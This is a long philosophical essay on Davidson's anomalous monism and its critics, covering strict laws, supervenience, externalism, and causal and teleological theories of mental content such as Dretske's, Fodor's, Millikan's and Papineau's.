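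Davidson calls a rule of thumb homonomic if it can be made more exact without changing its vocabulary, as when physicists refine a rough rule about how metals expand by adding more physics. He calls a rule heteronomic if making it exact would require different terms, and he puts all generalisations linking the mental and the physical in this class. He gives the example of a behaviourist who wants to define the belief that there is life on Mars. A man might count as having the belief if he answers "Yes" when asked. But he must also understand English and mean his "Yes" as an answer to that question, so each condition added to repair the definition brings in another mental term.

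Davidson's holism about the mind is the view that beliefs and desires depend on further attitudes in this way "without limit". He offered the failure of behaviourist definitions only as a hint, and it can't be more than that, because many failures don't show that nobody could complete the list. He later pointed out that all measurement is holistic, including that of length, so holism alone can't make the mental lawless.

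### Rationality and the measurement of length

Davidson's main argument begins with the measurement of length. If stick A is longer than stick B, and B is longer than stick C, then A must be longer than C. Suppose we lay the sticks side by side in pairs and seem to find that A is longer than B, B is longer than C, and C is longer than A. We wouldn't know how to assign lengths to them. We might decide that our test was faulty, or that the sticks had stretched, but we could not give up the principle and go on talking about length. Davidson calls such principles constitutive, meaning that they help to make something a measurement of length.

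Davidson thinks rationality is constitutive of having a mind in the same way. If Ruth says "It's raining" and then hangs out her washing, we look for an explanation that makes sense of both, perhaps that she wants to rinse the clothes again or is joking. If nothing she said or did fitted together, we would have no grounds for attributing any beliefs to her. This is the principle of charity applied to a whole person. New evidence about Ruth keeps coming in, so an interpreter must always be ready to revise earlier judgements to find the most reasonable overall pattern.

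Nothing in physics corresponds to this requirement. Davidson concludes that mental and physical concepts can't be tightly connected, because we must apply each kind according to "its proper source of evidence". Suppose someone proposes a law that whoever is in brain state B believes that it is raining. We then find a man in state B who says the sun is shining and goes out to water his garden. We must either accept an exception to the law or attribute to him a belief that doesn't fit what he says and does.

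A reductionist can answer that we may never meet such a man. Brains cause behaviour, so perhaps everyone in state B also behaves like someone who thinks it is raining. Two concepts can have different tests and still apply to exactly the same things. We check whether a triangle is equilateral by measuring its sides, and whether it is equiangular by measuring its angles, but every triangle that passes one test passes the other. Davidson therefore has to show that the standards for the mental and the physical would conflict, not just that they differ.

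John Campbell objected in 2020 that rationality can't be constitutive of the mind, because people often hold beliefs that make no sense given their other attitudes. This is less of a problem for Davidson, because to know that someone has a particular irrational belief, we must already know what their words mean, and we can find this out only if most of what they say and do is reasonable. But this shows only that thinkers must be mostly rational, and a strict law could still be true of mostly rational people.

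Davidson considered whether the indeterminacy of interpretation might explain why there are no laws. He held, with Quine, that several interpretations of a speaker can fit all the evidence equally well. If so, no physical fact could determine which was correct. But he regarded at least the less controversial differences between such interpretations as differences of notation, like giving a temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Anomalism*, a law could then mention what all the acceptable interpretations have in common. Davidson said that there would be no strict laws even without indeterminacy.

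### Kim's and McDowell's versions of the argument

In 1985, Jaegwon Kim tried to turn Davidson's remarks about rationality into a proof. Suppose Ruth believes that it is raining, and that if it is raining her washing is wet. Kim thinks we couldn't attribute these two beliefs to her without also attributing the belief that her washing is wet.

1. Anyone who has the first two beliefs must have the third, and this is true in every possible world.
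2. Suppose that strict laws pair the first two beliefs with brain state P1 and the third belief with brain state P2.
3. Suppose it is also a law of physics that P1 leads to P2. The laws of physics could have been different.
4. We could then derive the connection between the beliefs from the law about the brain, so the connection between the beliefs could have been different too.
5. This contradicts step 1, so there are no strict laws of the kind supposed in step 2.

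The argument usefully specifies how strict laws would damage rationality, but step 1 is a problem. People sometimes fail to draw obvious conclusions, and Davidson rejected strict psychological laws as well as psychophysical ones. Kim says he means step 1 as a norm about what Ruth ought to believe. But we can't infer from a norm what she will believe, and Kim needs a claim about what she will believe for the brain laws to explain.

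To allow for lapses, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests revising the claim to say that, necessarily, people with the first two beliefs have the third, other things being equal. A conflict seems to remain, because the matching generalisation about the brain could have been false even with that qualification, while the one about beliefs could not.

But the repaired argument still relies on exchanging mental terms for physical ones in statements about what is necessary, and such exchanges often turn a true statement into a false one. There are eight planets, and eight is necessarily greater than seven, but it isn't necessary that there are more than seven planets. Laws pairing beliefs with brain states would presumably be as contingent as the laws of physics. In a world where P1 did not lead to P2, different brain states might go with Ruth's beliefs, and the rational connection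 between those beliefs would still hold. Kim's argument therefore needs a defence of these exchanges, and the encyclopedia leaves open whether there is one.

John McDowell, also writing in 1985, relied on a broader idea of rationality. A reasonable person follows the rules of logic, but she also believes what her whole evidence supports and acts on everything relevant. McDowell thinks our grasp of what this requires can always turn out to be mistaken. When we finally understand someone after a struggle, we may learn that there are more ways of being reasonable than we had thought. He concludes that nobody can write down the requirements of reason as a complete set of principles, and that there can therefore be no strict laws about thinkers.

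When we come to understand someone, we have often only learned more about their situation, as Davidson's own account of interpretation would suggest. Even if McDowell is right about the requirements of reason, they concern what people ought to think, whereas a strict law would describe what people actually think. There may be no complete set of principles for what is funny, but it doesn't follow that no law could predict when a particular man will laugh.

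Other versions of the argument have similar trouble. In 1993 William Child pointed out that our generalisations about people are rules of thumb that we can apply only if we know a great deal about the particular case. But a strict law about when matches light would also be enormously complicated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the possibility that principles of reason have no fixed ranking. A doctor in an emergency can't both act at once and check all the evidence, and perhaps nothing determines in general which principle should give way. This is a good reason to attach "other things being equal" to every principle of reason, but it too concerns what the doctor ought to do.

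These arguments support a weaker claim than Davidson's. We would have to test any proposed law linking brains to beliefs by interpreting people, which means asking what makes sense of them. Brain science therefore could not replace interpretation while we were still establishing such a law. But no one has shown that a strict law would have to fail the test.

### An argument from externalism

In *Knowing One's Own Mind*, Davidson gives a different reason for thinking that psychological concepts can't belong to a system of laws like those of physics. We identify beliefs and desires partly by their relations to society and the environment, and he holds that the concepts are excluded "for this reason (if for no other)". Part of this argument counts against type identity.

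1. What a person believes depends partly on the causes and history of the concepts involved.
2. So two people can be in exactly the same brain state and have different beliefs.
3. If each kind of belief were a kind of brain state, people in the same brain state would have the same beliefs.
4. So kinds of belief are not kinds of brain state.

Anyone who accepts externalism about an ordinary belief, such as the belief that there is water in a glass, should accept this conclusion about that belief. The argument also rules out any strict law that a given brain state guarantees the belief. It does not rule out a law in the other direction, that everyone who believes there is water in the glass is in brain state B, because Oscar and Twin Oscar share a brain state and differ only in belief. Ruling out that law would require a different argument, such as the functionalist's claim that creatures with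 very different brains can have the same belief.

The natural reply is to choose a wider physical type. The law could be that people in brain state B believe there is water in the glass if H2O was around when they learned the word. A separate law could cover people who grew up with XYZ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Related Issues* describes two kinds of case meant to block this reply. One is Swampman, who shares Davidson's surroundings but, in Davidson's view, not his thoughts. The other is a traveller from Earth who has just arrived on Twin Earth and still thinks about H2O, although the people around her think about XYZ.

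Such cases refute laws that cover only the present. But Swampman and the traveller also have different physical pasts from the people they resemble, so neither case is a counterexample if the wider type includes the past.

### Concepts defined by causes

To exclude the wider type, Davidson must also assume that concepts defined by causes do not appear in strict laws. He thought so because such concepts select one cause from many. Ruth's belief depended on the rain, the daylight, the clean window and the working of her eyes, but we call it a belief about rain because we are interested in her reasons. Davidson says in *Problems in the Explanation of Action* (1987) that an ultimate physics would make no such selection. It would count as a cause everything near enough to have affected the event, given that no influence travels faster than light.

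The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Davidson often repeated this assumption but never argued for it. The assumption is doubtful as it stands. We call a patch of red skin a sunburn only if the sun caused it, so "sunburn" is a concept defined by a cause. Yet a physicist might be able to describe the state of the skin and the radiation that preceded it without using any concept of that kind, and this description might fit all and only sunburns. If a physicist could do the same for the history behind a belief about water, Davidson's argument would not apply to the wider type.

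This would be much harder to do for beliefs. The relevant history is the one in which a person learned to use a word, excluding the times she used it by mistake. We also have to decide which of the regular causes counts, and whether her concept covers all liquids that look like water or only one. Davidson thought we could settle these questions only by interpreting her, and so by using mental concepts. If a reductionist instead listed every actual history that has given someone a belief about water, the list would be no more a law than the one for people who believe that it is raining.

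Davidson's externalism and his views about interpretation therefore support each other in a limited way. Externalism shows that inner physical types are too narrow to be kinds of belief. His views about interpretation then have to show that no wider physical type could be a kind of belief either, and the gaps in the arguments about rationality matter again for this step.

Steven Yalowitz proposed another connection in 1998, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises. Under a strict law of meaning, a word might mean whatever causes people to use it, but then nobody could misuse a word. Davidson avoided this result by letting objects in the surroundings determine meaning. Many things can interfere between a cow and someone's saying "cow", so the link is loose enough to allow mistakes. Yalowitz himself finds this unconvincing as an argument against strict laws, because a strict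 law could still exist if it included enough conditions to cover the interference.

### Are other sciences any different?

Davidson accepted that if concepts defined by causes never appear in strict laws, neither do most concepts outside physics. Lars Bergström had offered an electronic calculator as an example of an open system governed by a strict law, since the buttons a person presses determine the numerals that appear. Davidson answered that the power might fail after the person presses the buttons but before the numerals appear. Geology, biology and economics also depend on the assumption that other things are equal, which he thought nobody could make precise.

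This doesn't damage his argument for monism. If no strict law mentions earthquakes, the same reasoning shows that earthquakes are events with descriptions in physics, which nobody doubts. But the lack of strict laws then can't be what makes the mind special. Davidson said that he knew of no important theoretical reason why the laws of many other sciences could not reduce to the laws of physics. He thought there was such a reason in psychology, because mental concepts are normative. A geologist uses standards of good reasoning to study rocks but doesn't apply those standards to the rocks themselves. When we explain what a person did, we identify the person's beliefs and desires partly by how far they meet our own standards.

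Davidson supports this with a thought experiment about regions of space that nobody can see into, which he calls black holes. They absorb and emit matter and energy, so physicists have to work out what happens inside them to explain events outside. The resulting theory would just be more physics, not a new science of black holes. He then imagines scientists studying animals in the same way, by recording the physical inputs to their bodies and the movements that follow. Davidson thinks they would also be doing physics and would tell us nothing about what the animals intended.

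The example shows that someone could do all this physics without using psychological concepts, but it does not show that physics leaves psychological facts undetermined. A physicist could likewise describe the motion of every molecule in a gas without mentioning its temperature, yet we can work out the temperature from the motions because we know how the two are related. Davidson has to show that no such relation holds between movements and intentions, and he again relies on the role of rationality to do so.

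### Does supervenience bring the laws back?

Davidson denied that there are strict laws linking the mental and the physical, but he also said that events alike in all physical respects can't differ mentally. Kim and others have argued that the two claims are incompatible. Let D be a complete physical description of Ruth as she looks at the rain, including whatever parts of her past and surroundings matter to what she believes. If the mental supervenes on the physical, anyone else who fits D must also believe that it is raining. So everyone who fits D believes that it is raining, without exception, and this generalisation looks very like the kind of law that Davidson said could not exist.

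Davidson replied in 1993 that supervenience requires some physical difference wherever there is a mental difference, but not the same physical difference each time. Ruth's brain might change in one way when she stops believing that it is raining, and her neighbour's brain might change in another. This is true, but it only means that there are many descriptions like D. Each would have its own generalisation, so he would have more apparent laws to explain away.

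Child suggests that these generalisations are too detailed to be useful for prediction, since nobody else is likely to fit D. But strict laws about matches might be just as useless in practice. Cynthia and Graham Macdonald reply that nobody can now state the laws, so nobody can use them to predict or explain a thought. Their reply keeps the wording of Davidson's principle but turns it into a claim about human ignorance, which a better-informed scientist might overcome.

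Davidson also suggested that the correlations between mental and physical properties hold only when other things are equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this suggestion attractive and notes that Kim had recognised the possibility. But if the physical description D already includes every relevant physical fact, it is hard to see what could be unequal between two people who both fit it. An exception would be a mental difference without a physical one. Davidson's original statement rules that out, so he could accept exceptions only by giving it up.

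Davidson has a better reply, which is to distinguish a true generalisation from a law. He settled on weak supervenience, which holds only in the actual world. The generalisation about D may then be true just because nobody except Ruth ever fits D. It would not imply anything about what another person would have believed if she had fitted D, so by Davidson's own standard it would not be a law. Strong supervenience does imply this, because it holds in every possible world. The dilemma that McLaughlin examines is hard for Davidson because the version of supervenience that avoids laws implies very little about how the mental depends on the physical.

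Davidson never argued for supervenience, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation and Supervenience* suggests why he might have wanted it. We predict that Ruth will open an umbrella because she thinks it is raining and wants to stay dry. A physicist with enough information could predict the movement of her arm. The two kinds of prediction would agree countless times a day, which would be an extraordinary coincidence if mental and physical properties were unrelated. Rough correlations might be enough to explain the agreement, since our predictions about people are only roughly reliable. Davidson could therefore give up exceptionless supervenience and keep the rough correlations. His argument for monism would be unaffected, because supervenience is not one of its premises.

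## Whether causes or biological functions can define content

A philosopher can agree with Davidson that content depends on the world and then try to describe that dependence without mental words such as "believes", "means" or "intends". The aim is to complete the sentence "S means X if and only if...", where S is a brain state, under that restriction. If someone succeeded, Davidson would be right about externalism but wrong to think that nobody can define the mental in non-mental terms.

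Dennis Stampe, who helped start this project in 1977, pointed out that a photograph of Judy looks just as much like her identical twin, Trudy. It is a photograph of Judy rather than Trudy because Judy played the right part in causing it. The simplest causal theory applies this idea to thoughts.

Simple causal theory: S means X if and only if Xs, and nothing else, cause S.

Suppose Anna looks across a field on a dark night and thinks "There's a horse", but the animal is a cow. A cow caused her brain state, so by this theory that state can't mean "horse". At best it means "horse or cow on a dark night", in which case Anna is right. The same happens with every mistake, because whatever causes the mistake becomes part of the content. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, since a disjunction is a statement with "or" in it.

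The other standard test case is a frog that snaps at any small dark moving thing. The thing is usually a fly, but a pellet will also set off the signal in the frog's brain that triggers its tongue. The signal might mean "fly", "food" or "small dark moving thing", and a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake only on the first two readings.

### Dretske: what a state has the function of indicating

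Fred Dretske started from how the rings in a tree stump indicate the tree's age. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) explains, he held that S indicates X on a particular occasion if X is the case and, given certain background conditions, the probability of X when S occurs is one. Since nothing can indicate what isn't so, indication alone can't account for error. Dretske added functions to account for it.

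Dretske: S means X if and only if S has the function of indicating X.

The height of the mercury in a thermometer depends on air pressure as well as temperature, but its function is to indicate temperature, and it keeps that function even when the reading is wrong. Brain states can acquire functions without a designer, through natural selection or learning. If Anna's brain came to use H because H occurred when horses were nearby, then H has the function of indicating horses, and it fails to perform that function on the dark night.

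Fodor objected that if Anna had seen a cow on a dark night while she was still learning, it would also have caused H, so it is unclear why she learned to detect horses rather than horses and badly lit cows. The theory can't settle this by mentioning that her teachers meant to teach her about horses. Dretske might answer that only the animals she actually learned from count. But if she saw all of those in daylight, H might mean "horse in daylight", and she would be wrong to apply H to a real horse at night.

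Dretske noticed a similar problem in some ocean bacteria that oxygen harms. Tiny magnets inside them respond to the earth's magnetic field and steer them down into mud with little oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby can steer them up into water with enough oxygen to kill them. The bacteria's magnets have then misrepresented where there is little oxygen, if indicating that is their function, but they have worked correctly if their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Selection favoured both, since the magnets indicate where there is little oxygen by indicating the direction of the field. The frog's signal is ambiguous in the same way, because it indicates flies only by indicating small dark moving things.

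In 1986 Dretske proposed that a state has a definite content only if the creature can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing. Then no fixed list of cues would cover everything the state responds to, so its function would be to indicate the distant object. The proposal seems to exclude innate perception, and Dretske later appears to have dropped it as a general requirement.

### Fodor: which causes depend on which

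Fodor tried to define content without biological functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the core of his theory.

Fodor: S means X if

1. it is a law that Xs cause S;
2. anything else that causes S does so only because Xs do, and Xs do not cause S only because the other things do;
3. this dependence holds now, and is not just a matter of which connection came first.

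Fodor offered only a sufficient condition. Adding "and only if" would turn it into a definition, but the sufficient condition alone would refute Davidson if it worked.

The theory handles Anna's mistake. On dark nights, cows cause H only because horses do and Anna can't tell the two apart. If horses stopped causing H, cows would stop too. But if she carried a torch and cows no longer fooled her, horses would still cause H. The third condition excludes cases like Pavlov's dog. The dog salivates at a bell only because it first salivated at food, but its salivating doesn't mean "food".

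Fodor's conditions favour "small dark moving thing" as the content of the frog's signal. If flies turned white, pellets would still set off the signal, whereas if small dark moving things stopped setting it off, ordinary flies would stop too. The frog has therefore made no mistake about the pellet. But if every small dark moving thing sets off the signal by producing one kind of pattern on the frog's retina, the signal's connection with the thing depends on its connection with the pattern, and by the same reasoning the signal means the pattern.

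People recognise horses by sight, sound and smell, so no single pattern plays this role for H. Breaking the connection between one horsy pattern and H therefore leaves the others in place, and there may be no basic connection on which all the rest depend. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa added that an electrode in the right place could cause H whether or not horses do. If so, condition 2 is rarely or never satisfied.

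The most serious objection concerns why cows' causing H should depend on horses' causing it. The natural explanation is that Anna mistakes the cow for a horse, which assumes that H already means "horse". Fodor could reply that his conditions require only that the dependence exists, whatever explains it. But if it exists only because H has a meaning, it can't give H that meaning. He needs a mechanism he can describe without mentioning content. Manfredi and Summerfield also argue in *Robustness without asymmetry* (1992) that Fodor fails to provide conditions that are both sufficient and free of mental terms.

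### Millikan and Papineau: what makes behaviour succeed

Ruth Millikan and David Papineau explain a state's content mainly by how a creature uses the state, rather than by what causes it. Millikan treats a representation as a signal between a producer and a consumer that natural selection or learning has shaped to work together. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, for example, nearby beavers dive. Diving helped their ancestors survive when there was danger, so the splash means that there is danger at that place and time.

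Millikan holds that S means X if and only if S is a signal from a producer to a consumer and X is what S must correspond to for the consumer to do its job in the way that explains why such consumers survived.

The frog's visual system is the producer, and the mechanisms that move its tongue are the consumer. Those mechanisms survived because they fed frogs, and they did so only when there was food in front of the frog. So the signal means "food", and the frog is wrong about the pellet. H plausibly means "horse" because Anna's responses to it, such as fetching a saddle, have succeeded when there was a horse.

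On this kind of theory, a signal can be false most of the time. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, imagines monkeys that give the eagle call whenever a cloud moves quickly. A false alarm only makes them look up, while missing an eagle could get them killed, so selection may favour calls that are usually wrong. The call still means "eagle", because looking up helps only when there is an eagle. Similarly, the function of sperm is to fertilise eggs, although nearly all sperm die without doing so.

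Millikan's formula may make contents too specific. Swallowing a fly doesn't help a frog if the fly carries a disease or a crow is waiting beside the pond. Karen Neander argued that, by Millikan's reasoning, the frog's signal should mean "uninfected food with no crow nearby". Millikan replied that nothing reaching the frog's eye carries information about infections or crows, so its visual system can't have the function of reporting them. But the light doesn't reveal whether a speck is nutritious either. If the light carries the information that there is food because such specks are usually food, it also seems to carry the information that the food is uninfected, as long as most flies are healthy. Millikan needs a principle that lets the signal's content include food but not the absence of infection.

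Papineau's formula is similar, but he adds an account of which result counts as success.

According to Papineau, S means X if and only if X is the condition that ensures that the behaviour S leads to will achieve the specific end of the system S belongs to.

The heart pumps blood, which helps to circulate oxygen and keep the animal alive. Pumping is its specific function, because a fault in the lungs can stop oxygen from circulating even when the heart is working. Papineau argues that, in the same way, the frog's prey-catching system has done its job once it has caught a fly, even if the frog can't swallow or digest it. He concludes that the signal means "flying insect", though he earlier thought its content was indeterminate. His argument settles where to stop in the chain of effects, but not which description gives the content, since the thing on the frog's tongue is both an insect and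 a meal. Davidson's distinction between the distance and the width of a cause also applies to effects, and Papineau has dealt only with distance.

For people, Papineau derives the contents of beliefs from those of desires. Selection or learning favoured a desire because it produced a certain result, and that result is the desire's content. A belief's content is the condition under which acting on it will satisfy the desires behind the action. If Anna wants to ride and goes for her saddle, she will get what she wants only if there is a horse in the field. She will also fail if the saddle is not where she thinks it is, so the truth of a single belief doesn't ensure success. Papineau suggests comparing many sets of beliefs that have one belief in common. But even if all her beliefs are true, Anna may fail because of conditions she has no beliefs about. Wholly new desires, such as a man's wish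 to bury his broken phone under a magnolia, are also a problem, because they have no past results for which selection could have favoured them. Papineau could reply that new desires are built from concepts that got their contents in simpler desires, but he would have to work this out in detail.

### Roles that reach into the world

A functionalist can define a mental state's content by its whole role in perception, reasoning and action. Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, called such roles "long-armed" if they include the things a person sees and handles, and "short-armed" if they stop at the skin. Harman, in *(Nonsolipsistic) Conceptual Role Semantics*, defended long-armed roles. Block preferred short-armed roles, together with a separate theory of reference.

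Harman holds that an inner state S means X if and only if S has a certain pattern of causes and effects that includes Xs, other inner states, and bodily movements.

According to Block, S means X if and only if S has a certain pattern of causes and effects inside the body and a further relation, such as a causal chain, connects S with X.

Neither formula is complete until someone specifies the pattern for each X, and Block insisted that the specification must not mention meaning. He thought the two versions might differ only in wording. Suppose a traveller from Earth lands in a lake of XYZ and radios home that she is surrounded by water. She is now seeing and touching XYZ, so her message would seem to be true. Harman avoids this result by considering only the normal context in which she uses the word. Block argued that after enough repairs of this kind, the part of the role that Harman places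 outside the skin is just a theory of reference.

The case of Anna's cow is hard for both of them. In *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, Block (1997) describes the problem as how to tell a state's correct connections from its mistaken ones, since people's actual roles include their errors. Anna would withdraw her claim if she saw the animal by torchlight, so perhaps the uses she would correct are the errors. But two people could be disposed to make the same corrections and still mean different things. Another suggestion is to describe an ideal role without errors, as physicists describe falling bodies without friction. But physicists can say what friction is, whereas nobody has yet said in non-mental terms what an error is. The frog's signal has almost no role in reasoning, so its role hardly favours "fly" over "food". This might not trouble Block, who by 1986 was willing to settle for a theory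 of human meaning only. He also described the view as a framework for a theory rather than a theory.

The verdicts on the two cases are as follows.

| | Anna takes a cow for a horse | The frog snaps at a pellet |
|---|---|---|
| **Dretske** | Mistake, if learning gave H the function of indicating horses | Unclear |
| **Fodor** | Mistake, because cows cause H only if horses do | No mistake: "small dark moving thing", or perhaps a retinal pattern |
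| **Millikan** | Mistake, because acting on H has worked when there was a horse | Mistake: "food" |
| **Papineau** | Mistake, because only a horse would satisfy her desire | Mistake: "flying insect" |
| **Harman and Block** | Mistake, if they can separate errors from the rest of H's role | Unclear |

Anna's mistake was a one-off, but some errors may be systematic. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, argues that Dretske, Fodor and Millikan have trouble allowing for such errors. For example, it could turn out that nothing is coloured and that our experiences of colour misrepresent things in the same way every time. Davidson cannot press this objection himself, because he also thought that our basic perceptual beliefs are about whatever regularly causes them.

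### Does it matter what the frog's signal means?

The disagreement about the frog arises because selection favours a trait for a series of effects. Suppose a new form of haemoglobin spreads among antelopes. It increases their uptake of oxygen, which lets them climb to higher ground, where better pasture makes them healthier. Selection favoured the haemoglobin for all of these effects, so its history doesn't determine which one is its function. The frog's visual system likewise spread because it responded to small dark moving things, which helped the frog catch them and get food.

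Neander chooses the beginning of the series. A frog's eye can't detect whether something is nutritious, so selection can't have favoured it for responding to nutritiousness. She concludes that the signal means "small dark moving thing", and that a healthy frog is right about the pellet. A frog with a damaged brain may snap at an experimenter's hand or its own legs, and then it is wrong. Neander thinks this fits the work of vision scientists, who assume that the brain represents how things look before it represents what they are good for. Others have proposed that the signal means "small dark moving food" or "fly".

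All these philosophers can agree about what sets off the signal, what the frog then does, and why frogs with this mechanism survived. A biologist who knew these facts would hardly need to choose between "food" and "fly". In 2021, Karl Bergman argued that the indeterminacy is acceptable here because it resembles vagueness and need not spread to human beliefs. That seems reasonable for frogs. But a reductive theory also has to explain, by the functions of Anna's brain states, how she can believe that there is a horse and not merely that there is a large animal with four legs. Frances Egan, commenting on the blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, wrote that no existing informational or teleological theory picks out contents this fine-grained. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* also describes some of the most important objections, including this one, as still lacking a satisfactory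 answer.

One response, content pragmatism, is to let content depend partly on what we want to explain. Reductionists can't easily accept this because, as Fodor pointed out, if the signal's content depends on how we choose to describe its function, nobody has found the content in nature. Neander (2015), in *Why I'm not a Content Pragmatist*, doubts that the view is a real alternative to dualism, naturalism and eliminativism (which denies that there is any content), because defending it against objections may turn it into one of them.

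Nicholas Shea instead asked in 2018 what a system must be like for talk of representation to explain its success. The system must produce some result in response to several kinds of input, and it must have kept doing so through selection, through learning, or because this helped it survive. Its inner parts must also carry information about its surroundings or share their structure. A plant that closes its flowers only in response to a drop in temperature fails the first requirement, while one that also responds to fading light barely meets it. Michael Rescorla and others think Shea's requirements are too easy to meet, and Egan questions how useful representational explanations are.

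Coelho Mollo and Millière's 2026 account of language models, which relies on selection by training, faces the same indeterminacy as the frog example. Engineers can reward only answers that seem accurate to them, so training may favour states that track the facts or states that track what engineers will accept. As long as the facts match what engineers will accept, the training history does not determine which function a state has.

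### Why Davidson expected no definition

Davidson thought that anyone who said what a creature needs in order to think, besides triangulation, would be giving an analysis of thought. In *Externalisms* he wrote that a satisfying analysis would probably amount to "a reduction of the intentional to the extensional", which "in my opinion, is not to be expected". "Intentional" here means having content, and an extensional description stays true when we replace one name for a thing with another name for the same thing. Davidson expected progress only from theories that already use ideas such as belief and reason.

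By itself, this is an opinion and not an argument. A little later he says that his own failure to analyse the concept of error "only reflects the fact" that nobody can reduce intentional phenomena to anything simpler. Here he uses irreducibility to explain the failure, so the remark can't also be a reason to believe in irreducibility. The failure might have another explanation, such as the difficulty of the subject. Forty years of failed definitions are some evidence for Davidson, but people failed for much longer to say what water is before they succeeded.

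The paper does give a more specific reason for doubt when it distinguishes reacting from judging. A heart that stops pumping has failed to perform its function, but it hasn't made a mistake about anything. Millikan can say that the frog's signal is false when the frog snaps at a pellet, but the frog has no idea that anything could be false, so Davidson would say that it reacts but does not judge. Even a perfect theory of what the signal means would therefore not settle whether frogs think. The formulas above mostly address why a state has one content rather than another, while Davidson asked what makes a creature a thinker at all.

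A reductionist could try to extend the theory to cover the idea of error. Suppose Anna shines a torch at the animal, sees its horns, and says "It's a cow after all". Perhaps her brain contains a further state whose function is to occur when a state like H has misfired, and her idea of error consists in having such states. Davidson makes this suggestion harder to dismiss, because he says that a grasp of error shows in behaviour, for instance when someone changes her mind because the new view fits further observations better. If grasping error affects behaviour, selection and learning could favour it.

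But a thermostat also corrects itself. Anna differs from it because the horns give her a reason to change her mind, and a reductionist has to explain this without mental terms such as "reason". Davidson thought we can see this difference in what people do but can't state it in non-mental terms. None of these theories has yet stated it, but he did not show that none could.

### Definitions without strict laws

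Davidson's main case against reduction was that no strict law mentions the mental. A reductionist can reply that a theory of content needs no strict laws. A tree may fail to grow a ring in a very bad season, yet its rings still indicate its age in normal conditions. The laws in Fodor's conditions could have similar exceptions. Millikan's and Papineau's formulas don't mention laws at all. Hearts have the function of pumping blood although no strict law guarantees that they pump, and if content depends on functions of this kind, it doesn't need a strict law either.

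Those who propose formulas such as "S means X if and only if S has a certain function" usually offer them as accounts of what content is, just as "Water is H2O" is an account of what water is, and not as strict laws connecting the mental with the non-mental. Using such a formula to predict a belief also requires some biology, and Davidson agreed that the generalisations of biology are not strict, so the predictions would be only rough. Papineau's theory could therefore be true even if Davidson was right about strict laws. If it is true, Davidson would have to give up only his further claim that the mental has no non-mental definition.

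To defend that claim, he has to rely on rationality. We find out what people believe by making sense of what they say and do, whereas Millikan would have us look at the history of their brain states, and the two methods might give different answers. Paul Pietroski invented a case in which they seem to. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that occurs in response to red things, which they enjoy seeing. These kimu climb a hill each dawn to see the red sunrise, and so escape the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley. Selection favours the new state only because it keeps them away from snorf, so by Millikan's formula it means "no snorf here". But if someone planted a red flag among a crowd of snorf, these kimu would run eagerly towards it, and an interpreter would say that they like red.

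Carolyn Price defends Millikan's answer by arguing that avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill than wanting to see red. That may be true of the hill, but it makes no sense in the case of the flag. Papineau replies that the case is underdescribed. If the new state only keeps the kimu away from snorf, it is natural to read it as being about danger. If it belongs to a general visual system that also helps them find apples or avoid blood, the condition for success in all these tasks may well be that something is red, and his formula then gives the same content as the interpreter does. The more purposes a state serves, the closer the results of the two methods are likely to be. Human beliefs serve a great many purposes, so Davidson would need to show that the methods still give different results for people, which the kimu example doesn't establish.

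## Whether thoughts identified from outside are inner states and causes

In *Knowing One's Own Mind*, Davidson compared thoughts with sunburn to answer people who infer from externalism that thoughts are not in the head. Only the sun can cause sunburn, though something else could leave another person's skin in exactly the same condition. But sunburn is still a condition of the skin. Similarly, Oscar's belief that there is water in his glass could be a state of his brain, even though it is about water only because of his past dealings with it.

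Andrew Woodfield argued that a state about an object outside the brain can't be a brain state, because no brain state presupposes that any outside object exists. Davidson answered that states and events presuppose nothing in themselves, although some descriptions of them do. For example, nobody could correctly describe a man as Davidson's grandfather if Davidson had never existed, but the same man could have lived without having grandchildren.

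This answers Woodfield, but it gives no positive reason to think that beliefs are brain states. Davidson's reason for thinking so was his argument from strict laws. In *Identity without Supervenience*, Gibbons (1993) gives a shorter argument, which starts from the example of someone reaching for a glass of water.

1. Oscar's belief and desire cause his arm to move.
2. Any physical event that has a cause has a physical cause that is enough to produce it. So some event in Oscar's brain is enough to make his arm move.
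3. If the belief and desire were separate from the brain event and also enough to move the arm, the movement would have two complete causes.
4. If they were separate and the movement needed them as well, the brain event would not be enough after all.
5. So unless our actions regularly have two complete causes, the belief and desire are the brain event.

Descartes would reject step 2. For anyone who accepts it, the argument supports token identity without a premise about strict laws, and it works equally well whether content is wide or narrow.

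### Burge's argument against token identity

Burge also thought that externalism counts against token identity, but his argument is about what could have been true of a thought, not where the thought is. It uses the example of the patient who believes he has arthritis in his thigh. Gibbons reconstructs the argument roughly as follows.

1. Let b be the event in the patient's brain that goes with his thought that he has arthritis in his thigh.
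2. If he had lived in the community that uses "arthritis" more widely, b would still have occurred, but he would not have had a thought with that content.
3. No thought could have had a different content from the one it has.
4. If b were the patient's thought, that thought could have occurred with a different content, which contradicts step 3.
5. So b is not the patient's thought.

Davidson can't avoid this argument by rejecting Burge's account of arthritis, because it also works with Putnam's example of aluminium and molybdenum pans. Burge did not claim to have proved step 3, but he found its denial very implausible.

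Davidson accepted Burge's premise about content and said that denying it would be absurd: "If two mental events have different contents, they are surely different events." But he rejected the conclusion because he thought that cases like Burge's show only that people who are physically alike can think different things, just as one of them can be a grandfather when the other isn't. Their thoughts are still separate physical events with different histories.

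This describes Oscar and Twin Oscar well, since each has his own brain. It fits Burge's patient less well, because he is one man in two possible situations. To block the argument, Davidson would have to reject step 2 and say that in the other community a different event, exactly like b, would have taken b's place. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he once counted events as identical if they had all the same causes and effects. He later replaced this test with one based on where and when events happen. Neither test settles how an event could have been different, so the fact that b would have had different distant causes in the other community doesn't show that it would have been a different event.

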